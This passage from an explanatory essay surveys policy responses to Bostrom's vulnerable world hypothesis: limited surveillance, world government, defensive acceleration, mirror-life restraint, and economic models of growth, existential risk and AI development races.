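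Hanson also says that he has never seen data showing that small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who examined an index of weapons' deadliness. The index rises extremely quickly up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle are about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small groups can do. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. The lack of a strong trend is a good reason not to build a Panopticon for present dangers, but it is weaker evidence about a future invention that might change the situation suddenly.

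Hanson also worries, more generally, that "bad cases make bad law". One extreme scenario may seem to require a much stronger government, while in another that government becomes a permanent tyranny, and it is very hard to weigh two unlikely extremes against each other. This difficulty does not favour either side, since doing nothing is also a choice. But it is a reason to distrust any calculation whose answer reverses when the assumptions change slightly, including the example above. Hanson suggests first improving the ways people govern themselves, to get more of the benefits of government with fewer of the dangers.

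In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, he predicted that people would soon try a stronger world government and that it would probably go badly. With no outside threat to unite people, it would inspire less loyalty than nations do, and it would promise more than it could deliver. He advised those who want a world government to wait, because a later, better-designed one would be more likely to last. That advice conflicts with Bostrom's concern about timing, and the choice between them depends on how soon a black ball might appear.

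Hanson has since become more worried about a world government that works well. He has long promoted "futarchy", in which people choose goals and betting markets select the policies most likely to achieve them. *Beware Competent World Govt* imagines a world futarchy that aims to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising while humanity comfortably dwindled to extinction. He also fears that a world government might decay, forbid settlement of other worlds or lead civilisation to destroy itself.

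In a discussion of that last possibility on Overcoming Bias, a reader imagined a world government that was as likely to destroy itself each year as a person is to commit suicide, about 13 in 100,000. It would have a 98.7 per cent chance of lasting a century but only a 26 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Other readers objected that governments do not have moods like individuals, and that several countries already have the weapons for such a disaster. If nine governments each had the same yearly chance of destroying everyone, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about six in a million. A single government is safer than many if any one of them could destroy the whole world, but many are safer if each could destroy only itself, because the others would survive.

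Creating a world government could also be dangerous. A group of countries about to gain control of the world would threaten everyone outside it, and its rivals might prefer to fight before it became too strong. Rapid shifts of power can cause wars for the same reason.

### Surveillance with limits

Bostrom suggests that "structured transparency" might make surveillance less dangerous. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. For example, a system for detecting attack preparations could hide people's names until those bodies approved an investigation. He thinks clever cryptography and institutional design might make the system both effective and harder to misuse.

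Requiring more approvals makes misuse less likely but emergencies harder to handle. Suppose five bodies must all approve a search, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is one in 100,000. But if each also had a 10 per cent chance of failing to answer in time, an urgent search would be delayed 41 per cent of the time. If approval from any three of the five were enough, the chances of misuse and delay would each be just under 1 per cent. These figures assume that the bodies are independent, and a government that appointed all five could defeat the safeguard without breaking any code.

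The software behind structured transparency could also have faults that appear only after years of normal use. Bostrom warns that even a well-run system might inspire other countries to build their own without the safeguards. And structured transparency does nothing to stop two states from attacking each other.

Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". The system would detect and stop catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now, with many kinds of privacy and the ability to pursue most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, based on mathematical proof where it applies and practical safeguards elsewhere, rather than a mathematical proof that a government will behave well.

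Nielsen is hopeful partly because people have hardly tried to design such a system. Past surveillance agencies served their governments, usually with little outside oversight or effective competition, and rarely shared the work among organisations with different motives. He sees these as obvious places to improve. He also notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet technology companies seem to have done individuals much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000.

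That comparison is only mildly encouraging, because Apple cannot arrest its customers and they can buy another phone. A system that prevented attacks would need police powers and could not let people leave. Nielsen does not offer a design, and he is very reluctant to accept anything like Bostrom's Panopticon. He suspects there are other ways to deal with a vulnerable world.

### Narrow institutions

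Bostrom's argument supports closer policing only of acts that nearly everybody condemns, such as destroying a city, and a global authority only for disputes that could lead to devastation. It gives no reason to police ordinary crime more closely or to let a world body set taxes. A narrow mandate would leave more room for countries to differ and to learn from each other. Keeping it narrow would be difficult, because an authority strong enough to overrule any state on weapons might be strong enough to overrule it on other matters.

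Bostrom suggests starting with the areas where a black ball seems most likely, especially biotechnology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Suppliers could check their customers' identities, laboratories could run background checks on staff, and governments could protect whistleblowers. The United States already vets people who work with certain dangerous pathogens, which has become more important since the anthrax attacks of 2001. But an attacker can look for a country with weaker rules, and the controls focus on samples of organisms even though knowledge and equipment are increasingly the greater concern.

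Even Tabarrok thinks that international agreements and monitoring have helped restrain nuclear weapons, and that similar limited measures might reduce other risks. Such measures would create far less danger of tyranny than a world state, but they would give little protection against a weapon from an unexpected field, or one that anybody could make from household materials.

Another post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that agreements among a few major powers can be as effective as a world government. Its example is greenhouse gases, since the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most of the world's emissions and could cut them sharply even if other countries did nothing. The same approach could prevent a nuclear war if the countries with the largest arsenals agreed. It would not be enough against a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, because an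 attacker could work in any country outside the agreement.

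## Can the order in which technologies arrive reduce the danger?

An alternative to policing the use of a dangerous technology is to have protection ready before it arrives. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He proposed it in 2002 for existential risks and later extended it to lesser disasters.

The order can matter even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and a complete defence against it in 30, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year in between. The total risk over those 20 years is about 33 per cent. If researchers delayed the weapon by five years and brought the defence forward by ten, the gap would shrink to five years and the risk to about 10 per cent.

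Bostrom advises researchers and funders to avoid work on biological weapons and on any method of altering the climate that one person could use alone. He also advises them to think twice before improving the machines that make DNA, and to favour tools for monitoring outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes. He concedes that the strategy is hard to carry out well. As David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about what it will do.

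As Bostrom accepts, ordering is not enough if no defence against the weapon is possible.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a broader programme on the same idea and calls it defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". In his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. He also wanted protection that works regardless of who is in government, as masks do, rather than systems such as surveillance that the people in control could misuse.

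Buterin's restatement in January 2025, *d/acc: one year later*, added emergency measures in case powerful AI arrived before the defences did. These included legal liability for harm and a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, and the approval would cover either every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a rival. Unlike masks and air filters, this system would need the cooperation of chipmakers and major governments.

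Nielsen objects that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make protection profitable. Suppose an air filter costs $100, saves its buyer $60 in illness costs and saves other people $200. Society would gain $160 from each filter, but the buyer would lose $40, so a self-interested person wouldn't buy one. Markets therefore supply too little protection of this kind, and Nielsen doesn't want to rely on altruism to supply the rest.

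He suggests taxing dangerous technologies, perhaps with an "AI danger tax" like a carbon tax, but notes that future harms are harder to handle than immediate ones. If a product had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. At $5 million a life, the annual tax would be $5 billion. If the chance were one in a billion, the tax would be $5 million. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a factor of 1,000, so the tax could be ruinous or trivial. Subsidising filters is much easier because their benefits can be measured.

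Some threats may also be too hard to defend against. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, including biological weapons, look much easier to make than to counter. They favour building the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Their objection applies most to defences that work against only one pathogen, and less to clean air. Between rival states, a defence that protects one country can also make it less risky for that country to attack another.

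### A map of possible inventions

Differential development requires some idea of which inventions are coming. Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls blindly from an urn, when people could look inside. He proposes a "metatechnological map", like the technology trees in strategy games, that would show which inventions depend on which others. Researchers could then identify the technologies that would by default destroy civilisation, which Bostrom calls black balls, and avoid developing them.

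Ćirković compares mapping technology to repairing a car. A car has tens of thousands of parts, but a good mechanic needs only a working picture of which groups of parts do what. He thinks technology can always be mapped this way because engineers develop it through steps that build on existing techniques. Part of the method already exists. Researchers in "exploratory engineering" work out what known physics would allow long before anyone can build it, and companies use expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations to forecast particular technologies.

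He answers the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map by saying that experts have often wrongly called things impossible. Auguste Comte said that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said that no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. These examples show that difficult things get done, but they also partly weaken his reply, because the map would require forecasting the next few decades of a field, and even a pioneer of flight could not do that for his own.

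An inaccurate map could do a lot of harm. Suppose there are 10,000 possible lines of research and ten of them lead to black balls. A map that correctly flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous lines and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would flag nine dangerous lines and about 100 harmless ones. Governments that closed them all would give up a lot of useful research and still leave one dangerous line open.

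An accurate map of the worst possible weapons would also be dangerous, because it could guide anyone who wants one. Ćirković doesn't discuss this, but one of his footnotes gives an example. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined atomic warfare, influenced Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction. Nielsen compares the effect to folk tales in which saying a demon's true name summons it. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies.

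Keeping the map secret would also be difficult, since a single leak would expose it. A less detailed map might be safer. It could mark a whole area as hazardous, so that funders know to be careful there, without describing any particular weapon.

### Mirror life

Mirror bacteria are the best recent example of restraint before invention. They are hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and thought that building one was probably at least a decade away.

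Conditions for restraint were unusually good. Only a few laboratories had the relevant skills, and no industry depended on the organism. Chemists can also make individual mirror-image molecules without creating anything that reproduces, and the scientists wanted that work to continue. These molecules may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Laser enrichment of uranium is harder to give up because it has commercial value and states have a military reason to want it.

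The warning about mirror bacteria did spread a dangerous idea, the problem Szilard faced in Bostrom's story of easy nuclear weapons. But Szilard's listeners in the story could have built a bomb that week, whereas nobody who read the warning could make mirror bacteria. Publishing early gave scientists and governments years to respond before research had advanced far enough for an attacker to make the bacteria.

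Since then, scientists have met to discuss the risks, including at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Researchers still disagree about how early to stop. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, could help produce drugs, but building one would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. The case shows that scientists can recognise a possible black ball and choose not to pursue it, but the recommendations are not binding, and it is not yet clear whether everyone will follow them once the work becomes easy.

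### Who should get dangerous knowledge?

Researchers must decide whether to publish discoveries that could help both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compared different fields and argued that publication does more good when attackers would probably have learned the information anyway, when defenders can use it, and when a remedy exists and can spread quickly.

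Software flaws often meet these conditions. A company can write a repair in days and send it to millions of computers. A paper on making a virus more contagious may meet none of them, because a vaccine can take years to develop and people then have to receive it one by one. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warned against assuming that computer security's habit of open disclosure would suit AI research, where some harms have no simple repair.

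*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that society should spread technologies that favour defence and restrict those that both favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Kitchen knives, for example, may favour attackers, but this rule would not restrict them because they can't cause a catastrophe.

The rule is hard to apply when the same tool helps both sides, because the result can depend on who gets it first. In the earlier example of a system with 100 software flaws, suppose each side can find 10 per cent of them, and a new tool raises that to 90 per cent.

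| Who has the new tool | Flaws the attacker can exploit |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 9 |
| Defenders only | 1 |
| Both sides | 9 |
| Attackers only | 81 |

Giving the tool to defenders first is best here, provided they repair what they find before attackers obtain it. A fully open release could produce a result closer to the last row if attackers adopted the tool at once and hospitals took a year to do so. Delaying attackers' access would help little with a tool that designs pathogens if defenders had no remedy to deploy.

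### Is it safer to stop growing?

Economists have studied the danger from overall growth rather than from particular inventions. In *Life and Growth* (2010), Charles Jones compares growth to Russian roulette, because nearly every new idea makes people richer but each carries a tiny chance of mass death. He asks whether a society should ever decide that it is rich enough and stop growing.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value in this way, because a richer person has more to enjoy in it.

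Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption per person. His formulas give the following values as people become richer.

| Consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption (γ = 1) | Value (γ = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's level | 6 | 6 |
| Twice as high | 6.7 | 13 |
| Ten times as high | 8.3 | 69 |

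Jones then imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. Using it is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk times the value of life is below the growth rate. The value of life starts at six, which gives 6 per cent, so society should use the AI at first. It should stop when the value of life reaches ten. If γ is 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, society should never start using the AI.

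The main exception is AI that also helps people live longer. Gains in lifespan don't lose their value as people get richer, so Jones finds that they could justify much larger risks.

Contrary to the assumption in these calculations, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that a society is still at risk after it stops developing technology, because some dangerous technologies already exist. They separate state risk, which comes from living with a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing new ones. A world that stopped inventing today would still have nuclear weapons, and any constant yearly risk of catastrophe makes one nearly certain eventually. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long either, since people would probably relive the dangers of the past century.

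Faster progress reduces state risk by shortening the dangerous period. If the risk is 1 per cent a year and safety is 50 years away, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving until then. If all progress were twice as fast, safety would be 25 years away and the chance would be 78 per cent. If advanced technology never became safe, catastrophe would eventually be certain at either speed.

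Transition risk, by contrast, may not depend on how long the transition takes. If humanity has to carry out ten dangerous experiments, each with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving them whether they take ten years or 100. But hurrying may make each experiment more dangerous. The next table uses invented figures, in which existing technologies carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. New inventions add another 0.1 per cent a year at normal speed, and this added risk grows with the square of the speed. All danger ends after the amount of progress that would take 100 years at normal speed.

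| Speed of progress | Years until safety | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-tenth of normal | 1,000 | 36% |
| Half | 200 | 78% |
| Normal | 100 | 82% |
| Double | 50 | 78% |
| Ten times normal | 10 | 36% |

Here, great haste and great caution are both dangerous. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. In a passage of the paper quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), they add that this rate can be finite when faster experimentation is disproportionately risky, but remains positive as long as there is any state risk. Its size depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

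### How wealth could buy safety

The argument for speed depends on having a reason to expect that people will eventually be safe. In an earlier version he wrote alone, summarised in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Aschenbrenner accepted that a larger economy might face more danger each year. He hoped that people would get rich enough to "pivot hard to safety", and that faster growth would make this happen sooner.

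In the later model, a planner for the whole world chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the most that society could consume, x is the share of A it actually consumes, and k sets the overall level of risk. The exponents α and β determine how strongly technology raises the risk and restraint lowers it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles A and society halves x, people consume as much as before, and the risk changes by a factor of 2 × ¼, so it falls by half. Safety is affordable in the model because β is larger than α.

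At first people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the planner spends nothing on safety and risk rises with technology. Once people are richer, extra consumption matters less than protecting a valuable future, so the planner spends more and more on safety and risk eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Risk falls fast enough to allow a chance of surviving for ever only if γ is greater than 1, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think fits the economic evidence.

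With γ at 1.5 and A growing by 2 per cent a year, the risk is 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap forward would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

In the long run, consumption in this example grows by 0.8 per cent a year, while the share of potential consumption that people actually consume falls by 1.2 per cent a year. After 200 years at those rates, they would consume about 9 per cent of what they could and give up the rest for safety. By comparison, Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, partly because it leaves out the cost of regulation. They also stress that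 their result is not an argument against strict rules, since growth helps largely by bringing such rules sooner.

### When nobody is planning for the world

The planner in the model counts the harm to everybody, but real governments may not. If 100 equal countries each chose their own safety spending and counted only the harm to their own people, each would ignore 99 per cent of the damage it might cause. With the same figures, and treating the value of the future as fixed, they would start to spend on safety about 150 years later than the planner. By then the risk would be above 3 per cent a year, and the chance of long-term survival would be far below 1 per cent, compared with 65 per cent under the planner. Faster growth would still help a little, because even selfish countries would eventually be rich enough to protect themselves.

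Rivalry can be worse than selfishness, because it can stop greater wealth from leading to any more safety. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise says that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, catastrophe would be certain if rivals never spent anything on safety, and growth would only bring it sooner. Half of all such worlds would be destroyed within about 135 years at 2 per cent growth, and within about 84 years at 4 per cent.

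Faster growth can even destroy a world that would otherwise have survived. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a case in which safety measures improve at the same pace however fast technology advances. Suppose the risk of destruction starts at 10 per cent a year, and after 99 years better safety measures have made any given technology 10,000 times less dangerous. If more powerful technology has meanwhile multiplied the danger by ten, the risk has fallen to 0.01 per cent a year. If it has multiplied the danger by 1,000, the risk is still 1 per cent a year. If these trends continue, the slower world has an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever, while the faster world has none because its risk falls too slowly.

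Institutions may well not speed up when technology does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns of "asymmetric acceleration", in which AI speeds up research but people think, negotiate and legislate no faster than before. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

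### Learning safety first

The case for slowing down also depends on what people do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and building stronger models. In this setup, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger of each advance, and it leaves existing models running for longer, so it helps only if safety research makes enough progress.

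Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed for 18 months. The final model's risk would be about 57 times a proposed monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task would take at least 17.2 months. If a rival is a year behind, the laboratory has 30 months in total, and the plan can work only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed.

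One solution is for the laboratory to work only on safety at first and then follow its original development path. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts development a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, leaving more for safety. Even if safety research is only a little more productive than the minimum any plan would need, this cuts the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. Gan's figures illustrate the logic and are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

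The plan also takes the rival's behaviour as given. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a technology that could destroy them both. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they can stop together at the point where the risk of going further outweighs the extra profit. If they find out too slowly, a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival follows. Both may then race for ever, which would make disaster certain.

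Trust matters as well as monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that would both rather stop immediately, but each fears that the other is a fanatic who never will. If that fear is strong enough, they race to disaster even when neither is a fanatic. With moderate trust, they could either both stop at once or race to disaster. Improving monitoring can then make the outcome worse before further improvements make it better, because a firm that will soon learn of its rival's decision has more reason to let the rival stop first.
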